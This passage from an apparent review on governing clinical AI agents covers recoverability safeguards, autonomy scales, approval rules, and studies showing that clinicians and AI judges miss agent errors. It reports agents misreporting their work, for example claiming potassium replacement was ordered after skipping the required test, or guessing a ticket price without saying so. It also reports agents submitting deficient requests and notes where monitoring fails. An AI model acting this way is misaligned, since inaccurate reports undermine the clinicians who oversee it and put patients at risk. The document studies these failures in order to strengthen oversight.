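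Liu and Liu distinguish reversibility, which concerns an action, from recoverability, which concerns the whole course of care. Staff can reopen the warfarin patient's outreach task with a click, but this does not help the patient if nobody realises the task needs reopening until the patient is bleeding.

A patient's care can also remain recoverable after an irreversible action. Nobody can take back a dose of warfarin once the patient has swallowed it, but a clinician can test the INR and lower the next dose. If the patient is already bleeding, treatments such as vitamin K can reverse the drug's effect.

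Care is recoverable only if people and software together can recognise when the agent should stop, interrupt it, work out what has happened and redirect the patient's care. An undo button helps with only a small part of this.

### Five safeguards for the warfarin patient

Liu and Liu's first safeguard is an obligation ledger, a list of everything that still has to happen for a patient, with a deadline and an owner for each item. The entry here might be "INR test by June 15", owned by a named nurse at the anticoagulation clinic, with a test location and a second way to contact the patient. This entry would stay open even after the outreach task was closed. To close the entry, the clinic would need a result that matches the patient and the planned test, a documented review, and any follow-up either completed or assigned to someone. Alternatively, an authorised person could cancel the test and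 record a clinical reason. The nurse would remain the owner until someone else accepted the entry.

The ledger addresses the failure because it lists contacting the patient separately from testing the patient's blood. It also has to remain in place after a change of model or a transfer to another clinic, or the obligation could disappear as the original reminder did.

Someone or something other than the agent then has to check the ledger. A missed test produces no event in the record, so software that reacts only to the agent's actions would not respond on June 15. Liu and Liu propose a separate monitor that checks whether deadlines have passed and compares the ledger with laboratory data and messages. The agent must not be able to change the monitor's rules or evidence.

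Fixed rules can detect a missed deadline or an entry with no owner. Liu and Liu would send ambiguous findings to a clinician and validate any model that assists the monitor. Results from *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) support their caution about models. In that test, models audited records of agents that had gone wrong without any outside attack, mostly in synthetic cases averaging 24 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 for telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but only 36 for locating the risky steps and naming the exact type of failure. A monitor built on such a model might correctly flag a run and still leave a clinician to search for the mistake.

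The third safeguard makes the agent's authority lapse while staff still have time to act, at a point Liu and Liu call a reauthorization boundary. If D is the test deadline and B is the time staff need to notice the problem, understand the case, contact the patient, and arrange and review a test, authority should lapse at D − B unless someone has confirmed the arrangements. If the deadline is June 15 and B is four days, authority would lapse on June 11. An alert alone would leave the agent free to postpone the test again.

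When authority lapses, the agent's permissions narrow. Liu and Liu describe four levels: acting under delegation, acting under restrictions, recommending only, and human control. From June 11, the agent could still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations, but software would block another postponement or a dose change. The patient would keep taking warfarin as prescribed unless a clinician decided otherwise. If the patient reported serious bleeding, the case would go to urgent care without waiting for anyone to renew the agent's authority.

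The last safeguard is for a clinician to take over. The anticoagulation clinic would receive the last verified INR and dose with their dates, the agent's earlier actions, the open obligations and the reason for the lapse. To complete the takeover, a clinician would have to confirm that they understood the patient's current state and accept responsibility for the unfinished work; opening the message would not be enough. If nobody accepted within a set time, the case would go to a backup service.

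Even after a good INR result, the agent would regain its authority only after a clinician had checked that the new monitoring plan was workable and renewed that authority for a defined scope and period.

### The cost of more safeguards

Nobody has tested this combination of safeguards in patient care. Liu and Liu present it as a proposal and leave the thresholds to clinical teams, so the four-day buffer above is only an illustration. If the buffer is too short, authority will lapse too late to help, and if it is too long, clinicians will have to take over many cases that would have resolved themselves.

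*The cost of monitoring warfarin in patients with chronic atrial fibrillation* reports that patients in Swedish primary care missed 11% of INR visits with physicians and 17% with nurses. At those rates, a clinic with 600 INR appointments a month would have 66 to 102 missed visits. If each led to a ten-minute takeover, clinicians would spend 11 to 17 hours a month on them. The added workload should be lower because some patients would rebook before the agent's authority lapsed, and clinics already spend time chasing missed visits.

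Liu and Liu acknowledge that frequent interruptions could lead clinicians to approve renewals out of habit. When requests exceed the staff's capacity, they recommend giving the agent less to do or adding supervisors, rather than silencing the monitor. They also expect little benefit for short tasks that end with a clinician's review. In fragmented care, there may be no clinician able to take over.

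### Ordinary care loses follow-ups too

Clinics lose track of tests even when no agent is involved. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* found that one in seven actions recommended in radiology reports at a single US institution never happened. Estimates vary widely with the setting and definition. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites estimates that between 1% and 22.9% of inpatient admissions involve a failure to follow up test results.

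INR tests can also be missed. *OpenSAFELY* examined the records of 164,000 people in England who had been taking warfarin before March 2020. About one in five had no INR test recorded between March and May. The normal rate of missed tests was probably lower, because this was early in the Covid-19 pandemic and some patients had switched to other drugs.

An agent could lose some follow-ups and still lose fewer than the clinic did before, but its failures might follow a different pattern. A busy nurse may forget one patient, while an agent with a faulty rule for closing tasks could remove the reminder for every patient who travels. Kantor warns that agents sharing the same model can make the same error in parallel. Liu and Liu propose comparing an agent's patients with similar patients managed by people over the same period, because comparing the agent only with its own past performance could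 miss a fault present from the start.

### Trials of similar safeguards

Researchers have tested parts of this approach in ordinary care, with mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials that used software to find patients whose follow-up was late. In one trial, patients at risk of delayed cancer diagnosis were evaluated sooner, and more of them received follow-up care. In the other, the researchers emailed clinicians, then telephoned them, then informed clinical directors. Follow-up became more timely, but some clinicians did not respond to the warnings, so backup was needed. This supports Liu and Liu's requirement that someone accept responsibility before a takeover is considered complete.

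Larger improvement programmes have had less success. In *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024), teams at 11 US veterans' medical centres received software for finding missed results, coaching and a menu of possible improvements. Before the programme, the median centre followed up 74% of abnormal results that might indicate colorectal cancer and 68% of those that might indicate lung cancer. The programme changed these rates by an estimated −0.8 and +0.4 percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly six points either way. The researchers used software to identify missed results and did not check individual charts, so some patients may have had follow-up that the software did not detect.

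The centres made 47 changes in total, most often giving patients better access to their results. None set aside more time for clinicians to review and act on results. Zubkoff and colleagues also could not ensure that teams acted on the missed results the software found.

A trial in general practice also found no clear benefit. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that practices with a tool for flagging abnormal results followed up 76.2% of patients, compared with 70% in the control group. The estimated effect was an increase of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 2.8 to an increase of 7.9.

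Systems that track a patient through several stages of care look more promising. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines* reviewed ways to improve follow-up of lung nodules, small spots on a scan that can be early cancer. Some tracking systems achieved follow-up rates of up to 90%, but the studies had a high risk of bias and were often not randomised.

These trials suggest that the ledger and monitor will help little unless a clinician has the time and responsibility to act on what they show. The clinician's takeover from the agent therefore needs testing most. Liu and Liu propose interrupting agents partway through a case, either at random or near a reauthorization boundary, and measuring how quickly and accurately a clinician can take over. Some clinicians would have only the EHR, while others would also get the agent's raw history or a structured handoff. For the warfarin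 patient, the test would be whether the clinician notices that the INR is overdue.

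## Which actions should need a clinician's approval first?

Most published schemes would require a clinician to approve any change to a patient's treatment but let an agent send reminders and book follow-up visits within set limits. They differ on routine clinical actions, such as renewing a long-standing prescription. They can also misclassify administrative actions that look minor but may cause harm much later, such as cancelling a referral.

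### Five levels and two boundaries

Liu and Liu (2026), who also gave the warfarin example, propose a five-level scale of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The illustrations here come from the cholesterol case.

| Level | Name | What the agent may do | In the cholesterol case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supply information | Shows the LDL result and the guideline |
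| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a course of action | Suggests a statin; the physician writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that takes effect once a clinician authorises it | Pends the statin order for signature |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval for each case | Orders the repeat cholesterol test under a protocol |
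| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt it over time | Starts the statin, follows the results and adjusts the dose |

The first boundary is between A1 and A2, where the agent starts preparing actions that software can carry out. At A1, a physician who agrees with the advice still has to choose the drug and dose. At A2, the agent has made those choices and one click releases them, so the physician can approve a mistake with much less effort. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for each case. Pressing "sign all" under twelve unread orders would not meet that standard.

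The second boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the agent starts acting without case-by-case approval. A clinician may have written the protocol it follows months earlier, but nobody decides whether that protocol suits the particular patient before the agent acts.

### Why a product has no single level

Liu and Liu assign a level to a specific task and action within a workflow. The level depends on who or what can carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it for the particular patient. Epic's Art, for example, works at two levels during the same visit when it summarises a chart (A0) and drafts orders for signature (A2).

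The workflow matters because the same output can have different effects. A summary shown on a physician's screen is A0. If the software files that summary in the record without case-by-case approval, the action is A3. A hospital could move from A0 to A3 by changing one setting, without changing the model.

Level numbers also differ between schemes. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a level 3 agent may only draft and queue actions for a clinician's sign-off, which Liu and Liu would call A2. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) uses level 3 for "supervised autonomy". A hospital comparing products should ask what each agent can do without prior approval.

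### In, on and out of the loop

The American Medical Informatics Association's infographic *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* divides human oversight of AI into three categories. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves the AI's proposal before any action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review.

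These terms are easier to remember than A0 to A4 but less precise. They put a physician who writes an order after reading advice in the same category as one who signs an order the agent has prepared. "On the loop" is even vaguer. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a text on governing clinical agents, uses it for someone who reads the logs afterwards. A nurse in that role can only send a correction for a wrong message that a nurse watching the agent work might have stopped.

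AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, a draft for discussion at its 2026 policy summit, calls for more human oversight as the potential harm rises. It also counts the degree of supervision as one of the factors that make a tool risky. A hospital deciding which actions need approval has to start with the harm each action could do if nobody checked it. It can't use both of AMIA's ideas to set the rule, because the risk would then depend on the supervision the hospital was trying to decide.

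Utah's draft bill of November 24 is more exact about what counts as review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five arrangements:

- The reviewer checks only a sample of outputs.
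- The reviewer checks an output after it has reached the patient.
- The reviewer confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
- The output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.
- The reviewer is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly.

The fourth exclusion conflicts with *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a proposal for managing chronic disease. In that proposal, the harness carries out some actions alone and holds others until a clinician decides. For a middle group, which includes standard increases in medication that guidelines support, it shows the clinician a recommendation and goes ahead if nobody responds in time. The weakness of this design is that a physician who doesn't respond may be away rather than in agreement.

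### Automation scope of practice

A scope of practice sets out what a nurse, pharmacist or other professional may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to software. Under its approach, a hospital divides a workflow into tasks, gives each task a tier, checks for reasons to require more review, and decides who may act on the output.

| Tier | What the AI may do | Examples |
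|---|---|---|
| 0: nondelegable | Provide information or options only | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, treatment selection |
| 1: assistive | Draft or summarise for a clinician to check | Clinical notes, summaries of past results |
| 2: supervised analytic | Suggest possibilities that a clinician must accept, change or reject | Possible diagnoses, warnings about drug interactions |
| 3: conditionally delegated | Carry out predefined steps under institutional rules, with an audit trail | Follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders |

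Unlike Liu and Liu's levels, the tiers start with the task, so choosing a treatment stays in tier 0 however capable the software is. This makes the tiers more useful to a committee writing rules, but they leave a gap at A2 because Pan and colleagues don't say whether an agent that may offer only "options" may also pend a statin order for signature.

Thongprayoon and colleagues propose a similar division for kidney care, in which some actions run automatically, some need a clinician's confirmation, and others go to a clinician for a decision. They would let an agent monitor laboratory values and look for missing tests on its own.

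### What decides where an action belongs

Five criteria recur across these schemes, though the wording varies:

- **Severity:** how badly a wrong action could hurt the patient.
- **Reversibility:** whether staff can undo the action, and at what cost. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a property of the action itself. A physician's approval does not make an action easier to undo.
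- **Time pressure:** how soon harm could follow, and how long the patient can wait for a decision.
- **Ease of checking:** whether a clinician can quickly compare the output with reliable evidence.
- **Uncertainty:** how far the data, the model or the medical evidence leaves the right choice open.

Pan and colleagues also consider equity, because a model may work less well for some groups of patients and an individual physician is unlikely to notice this.

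When an action is urgent, there is less time to correct a mistake, which is a reason to require approval first. But waiting for approval can also hurt the patient. Pan and colleagues accept that an emergency may require action first and a documented review afterwards.

The five criteria omit how long an error may go unnoticed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that submits a prior authorisation request to an insurer. The work is administrative, but a mistake leaves the hospital before anyone looks at it. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, which covers AI that acts physically on patients, such as surgical robots, Liu and Liu (2026) ask whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the consequences. The criteria for software agents should include detection too, as the warfarin patient's closed reminder shows.

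### Five actions compared

The ratings below are for a typical adult outpatient.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Time pressure | Ease of checking | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a chart | Usually low; high if a key fact is missing | Easy until someone relies on it | Low | Statements easy, omissions hard | Moderate |
| Drafting a portal reply | Low for directions, high for new symptoms | Easy before sending | Depends on the symptom | Fairly easy with the chart open | High for new symptoms |
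| Renewing a statin | Usually low | Easy to cancel, though the patient may have taken some | Low | Easy if tests and medicines are up to date | Low if the patient is stable |
| Changing an insulin dose | High | Nobody can take back an injected dose | Often hours | Hard; depends on readings, meals and illness | High |
| Cancelling a referral | From none to a missed cancer | One click, if someone notices in time | None visible | Hard if the reason is outside the record | Depends on the reason |

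Pan and colleagues put **summarising a chart** in tier 1 and ask the clinician to check sources, dates and omissions. Experts interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) were more cautious. One warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would cause "terrible mistakes" at a large enough scale. A hospital can meet both concerns by letting the agent show a summary without approval but requiring a clinician's signature before it enters the record.

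Drafting a reply to a patient's portal message is low risk if a clinician reads the draft before sending it. In a hypothetical case from Pan and colleagues, some drafts are too reassuring or miss signs that the patient needs urgent attention. Epic's Ask Emmie answers patients during the chat, so the same question about a new symptom could get a reviewed reply if sent as a message and an unreviewed one if asked in the chat. A sensible starting rule is that a clinician sends anything about symptoms or treatment, while the agent may send directions to the clinic.

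The schemes disagree most about **renewing a statin**. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose, so it resembles a routine tier 3 step, but it also involves judging whether the treatment still suits the patient, which belongs in tier 0. Utah's pilot is moving towards renewal without prior review. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, mostly from one university-associated hospital system. Only 23.5% supported refills of low-risk drugs without a clinician's signature for patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported them for complex patients.

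One respondent pointed out that refill requests help clinicians notice who is due for a visit. That is a good reason to keep telling clinicians about overdue visits, but an agent could do so without needing a signature on every refill. Of the five actions, renewing a statin for a stable patient is the best candidate for delegation, after a period in which clinicians approve each renewal.

**Changing an insulin dose** should need approval every time. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, and the right dose may depend on a missed meal that the record doesn't mention. Pan and colleagues' tier for treatment selection would rule out autonomous changes. But a clinic using the default route in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* might classify an insulin increase as standard and let it proceed if the physician didn't answer. In LaRocco's survey, no more than 5%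 of prescribers supported unsigned refills of high-risk drugs. If the agent detects a very low glucose reading, it should alert the patient and the on-call clinician at once, which doesn't require permission to change the dose.

**Cancelling a referral.** A hospital that treats this as scheduling could place it in tier 3. Liu and Liu, in their work on recoverability, list cancelled referrals among the actions that can make a patient's decline harder to detect. Suppose an agent finds two cardiology referrals and cancels one as a duplicate, but the other has expired. Nobody may notice until the patient asks months later why the clinic never called. A clinician should approve the cancellation first unless a fixed rule confirms that another referral for the same problem is active and has a booked appointment.

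### The case for approving every clinical action

The World Medical Association (WMA) wants a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care and to keep final authority over them. This rule is easy to understand, and it lets a physician add what the record lacks, such as a patient's fear of a particular treatment. It also avoids arguments about which actions are minor, which a hospital could easily misjudge, as the referral example shows.

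The main drawback of requiring approval for every action is the time it takes clinicians. The Wisconsin physicians described earlier received about 41 messages about test results, medical advice and prescriptions over eight clinic hours. If an agent prepared three actions for each message, as it did for the cholesterol result, and a physician spent one minute checking each action, the checks would take about two hours, compared with the 71 minutes these physicians spent on their whole inbox. A hospital that requires approval for everything without giving clinicians time for it may end up with hurried reviews, which would not count under Utah's draft.

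AMIA also favours having people make clinical decisions, but says that a clinician checking the output is not enough. It wants people to oversee the tool's design, the decision to deploy it and its performance afterwards. This is sound, because a physician reviewing one statin order can't see that the agent has made the same mistake in 200 others.

### The case for delegating reliable cases

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that some cases go to the AI alone, some to a clinician alone, and some to both together. The choice would depend on the task, the clinical context, how much the decision matters, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and people.

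One example is COBIx, a tool that examines images of bowel biopsies. A pathologist reviews all poor-quality slides, all abnormal or uncertain results, and any case in which the patient's history suggests a disease the tool cannot recognise. The tool may report a biopsy without a pathologist's review only if it confidently classifies the tissue as normal and the endoscopy (the camera examination of the bowel) was also normal.

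The second source of evidence is the best part of this design because a confidence score comes from the same system that may be wrong, and Jia and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident. For statin renewals, separate software could check for a recent visit, new diagnoses and interacting drugs before the agent acted. The agent's own summary could not serve as this check, because a missed search would affect both the summary and the decision.

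The tool may save only a modest amount of work in pathology. Bowel biopsies make up about 10% of tissue requests, and 30% to 40% of them are normal, so the tool could report at most 3% to 4% of a laboratory's requests on its own. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these are probably the quickest cases to read. They also worry that trainees would see too few normal samples to learn from. Three of the eight authors have ties to Histofy, a company that develops AI for pathology.

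It is also unclear how well the approach would work for agents. COBIx receives a defined type of image and chooses among five categories, while an agent gathers its own evidence and may miss some. Jia and colleagues consider image analysis more suitable for delegation than intensive care, where patients' conditions vary and change quickly.

### Can approval make results worse?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that human review may reduce performance as models become more accurate (Southwick, 2026). This could happen if clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected mistakes.

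Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of its errors that clinicians correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they make wrong. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians reviewing an agent's outputs correct half the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs. Review then lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.8% for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, but raises it to about 2.5% for one that is wrong only 1% of the time. With these figures, review reduces errors only if the agent's error rate is above about 3.8%.

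Emanuel's argument is therefore strongest for narrow tasks that an agent almost always gets right, and weak for long clinical tasks, where the best agents in recent tests still failed about half the time. The formula also counts every error equally, even though the good a physician does by preventing one fatal insulin overdose far outweighs the harm of making several unnecessary edits to a message.

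Approval requests can also take up clinicians' attention, even when they don't make any single decision worse. Liu and Liu think reviewing every small step is impractical and would focus oversight on the points that change a patient's course of care. For the warfarin patient, the agent would ask a clinician about the postponed test and the closed reminder together, even if it could send routine messages without approval.

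### What would justify more authority

Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association wants agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes three ways to run a tool, each of which produces different evidence. A hospital could use them in turn for statin renewals:

1. The agent makes recommendations in the background and nobody acts on them. Researchers compare them with physicians' decisions and later outcomes.
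2. Physicians see the recommendations and approve or change them. The hospital records their edits, rejections and workload.
3. The agent renews prescriptions for a narrow group of stable patients. Staff handle the cases it escalates and audit a selection of the rest.

A tired physician may accept a bad recommendation, so a high acceptance rate at the second stage would not be enough to show that the agent's recommendations are good. Independent reviewers should examine a sample of the recommendations without seeing the first physician's decision.

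A hospital would also need to properly review roughly 3,000 renewals, and find no dangerous errors, to show with 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than about one renewal in 1,000. If each physician received 14 prescription messages a day, as in Wisconsin, and one in ten concerned a statin, 50 physicians would receive that many statin messages in about 43 clinic days. The result would apply only to the kinds of patients reviewed.

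The agent must also hand a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. In LaRocco's survey, 67.4% of prescribers would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent escalated cases below a calibrated confidence threshold. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, decisions reported at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A hospital can test this by grouping past decisions by reported confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

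A good record of correct decisions isn't enough if staff can't recover from the agent's errors. Before letting an agent renew prescriptions without approval, a hospital could enter a wrong renewal in a test system and see whether staff find and cancel it before the simulated patient collects the medicine. Liu and Liu propose recording such results in an autonomy safety case, a document that links the agent's authority to evidence from the place where it works and lists the remaining risks.

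They regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. PHTI argues instead that health care needs to move towards supervised and full autonomy to realise AI's full value. PHTI may be right about access and cost, but its argument doesn't show that any particular action is ready for greater autonomy.

### What should reduce it

An agent should sometimes face tighter limits for a particular patient. Pan and colleagues would move a task to a stricter tier if the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, or the case falls outside the model's validated uses. A patient may also withdraw permission. A statin renewal should go to a clinician if the patient has new muscle pain or the medication list has an unexplained gap.

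The hospital should also restrict the agent for everyone when its model or harness changes, when an audit finds a dangerous pattern, or when there are too few staff to handle escalations. Jia and colleagues propose reviewing the delegation rules after any update to the AI. The hospital could return renewals to A2 while it repeats the tests, or suspend them if the agent has already harmed patients.

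The harness in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* adjusts an agent's freedom according to how reliable it has been. Software can safely tighten the agent's limits when a warning sign appears, provided clinicians can take on the work. Loosening them automatically is riskier, because a month of easy cases could make an agent look ready for harder ones. Liu and Liu's rule for the warfarin patient would prevent automatic loosening by requiring a clinician to renew the agent's authority.

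## Do clinicians catch an agent's mistakes when they review its work?

Clinicians often miss mistakes when they review AI output. In one simulation, primary care physicians overlooked about two thirds of the faulty messages an AI tool had drafted, and 90% said they trusted the tool. The best experiments so far test single outputs, such as a message, a diagnosis or the reading of a scan. None placed an error in a pended order or in the middle of an agent's long run, so there is still no reliable estimate of what share of an agent's mistakes clinicians would catch.

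### Messages with planted errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients and edit them before sending. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

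PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. Only one physician corrected all four, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

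The simulation had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch, and some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. The participants also didn't know the patients. A physician who remembers that a child has diabetes may read the same message differently.

### Wrong advice on diagnoses and scans

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

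Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the flawed-advice group and 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell about twice as much as these averages. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group may never have read an error.

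The trial doesn't show how these physicians would have done without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of physicians using AI, that the trial also can't show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course.

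Sánchez also describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, which the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

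Readers can also relax when software flags nothing. In a British study, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. A physician who reads an agent's list of "outstanding problems" faces a similar risk if the list omits one.

Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI system. A resident's mistaken note could therefore mislead a supervisor too, although a resident writes far fewer notes than an agent can.

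| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of outputs with errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, portal messages | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 (22%) | Missed about two thirds of faulty drafts |
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnoses | 44 physicians, half of them given errors | 3 of 6 (50%) | Reasoning score 14 points lower |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%), after ten correct | 20% to 46% rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |

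The researchers made errors common so that they could measure how clinicians responded with few participants. In a clinic, errors in any one kind of message or order should be rarer, which probably makes them harder to catch. But clinicians there know that real patients depend on them, and they can phone a patient or ask a colleague. These differences could raise or lower the catch rate, so the figures in the table are a poor basis for planning hospital staffing.

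### From one answer to a whole run

The closest study of clinicians reviewing an agent's work in practice comes from Stanford. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital physicians worked for ten weeks with a system that drafted a summary of each patient's hospital stay every night. The system revised each draft against the notes in date order, cross-checked it and added citations, but it placed no orders. Physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges.

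The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented statements in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". That conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers learned of the omissions from the physicians who noticed them. They did not plant errors or have every chart checked independently, so the number of omissions the physicians missed is unknown.

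A physician reviewing a long run faces an extra difficulty that none of these studies of single outputs can capture. Ghafouri (2026) states it formally in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* for AI models that judge agents' runs. Take a correct run and a copy with one error, and let Δ be the reviewer's ability to tell them apart:

Δ = probability of flagging the faulty run − probability of flagging the correct run

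If the reviewer sees only the final answer and the error doesn't change it, the run with the error looks identical to the run without it. The reviewer will then flag both equally often, so the expected value of Δ is zero. This is true for even a skilled and careful physician, as it is for a model. An agent makes this kind of error when it skips a required potassium test but still reports "potassium replacement ordered".

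Ghafouri confirmed this with six AI judges and 416 faulty runs on MedAgentBench. When the judges saw only final answers, Δ was about zero for errors that left the answer unchanged, and the judges flagged 56% of correct runs. When judges instructed to examine each step also saw the agent's tool calls, Δ rose to 0.46. When they saw the record's responses as well, Δ reached 0.81 and false alarms fell to 7%. AI judges don't tire after 30 steps, so these figures don't predict how physicians would perform with the same log.

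Studies of people outside medicine suggest that being able to see an agent's steps is far from enough to catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 employees of a technology firm a web-browsing agent that displayed each step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three participants noticed.

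In a later study with 12 participants, those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The agent's steps in the cholesterol case would look just as reasonable if its search had missed a diabetes diagnosis.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable trials (39%). In 34 of the 43 trials where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

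Beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. Clinicians have deep knowledge of their field, so they might do better than the average participant, but familiarity with an agent may do little to help them catch its mistakes.

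Clinicians probably tend to accept an agent's plausible conclusions, as they do with single answers, because an agent's final summary is itself a single answer. But the share of errors they catch is likely to differ. Some of an agent's errors are probably harder to catch than an error in a message because they occur in steps the clinician never opens. Others may be easier to catch, such as a wrong dose in a pended order, because the dose is a specific number that a pharmacist can check again before the patient receives the medicine.

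A model that can find errors when asked may still let them through when it works as an agent. In *Hard to Halt*, a test of insurance requests for genetic sequencing, Gemini 3 Pro identified 91% of the problems in deficient requests when researchers asked it directly. When it filled in the forms as an agent, it submitted nearly all of the deficient requests.

### Why careful people miss errors

The first cause is that errors are rare. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research found that reliable automation also makes people monitor less closely.

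One AI user told Dissanayake's team, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed somewhat, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Clinicians might likewise supervise an agent more carefully after an obvious mistake, but return to their usual level of supervision within a day.

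Alert fatigue, which hospitals know from medication alerts, is a related problem. Clinicians get used to overriding warnings because doing so is usually right. In an outside evaluation of an Epic sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of alerts were false, so a clinician who dismissed every one would have been right most of the time. With a reliable agent, clinicians form the opposite habit of signing without reading, because if 99 of 100 pended orders are correct, signing them all lets through only one error.

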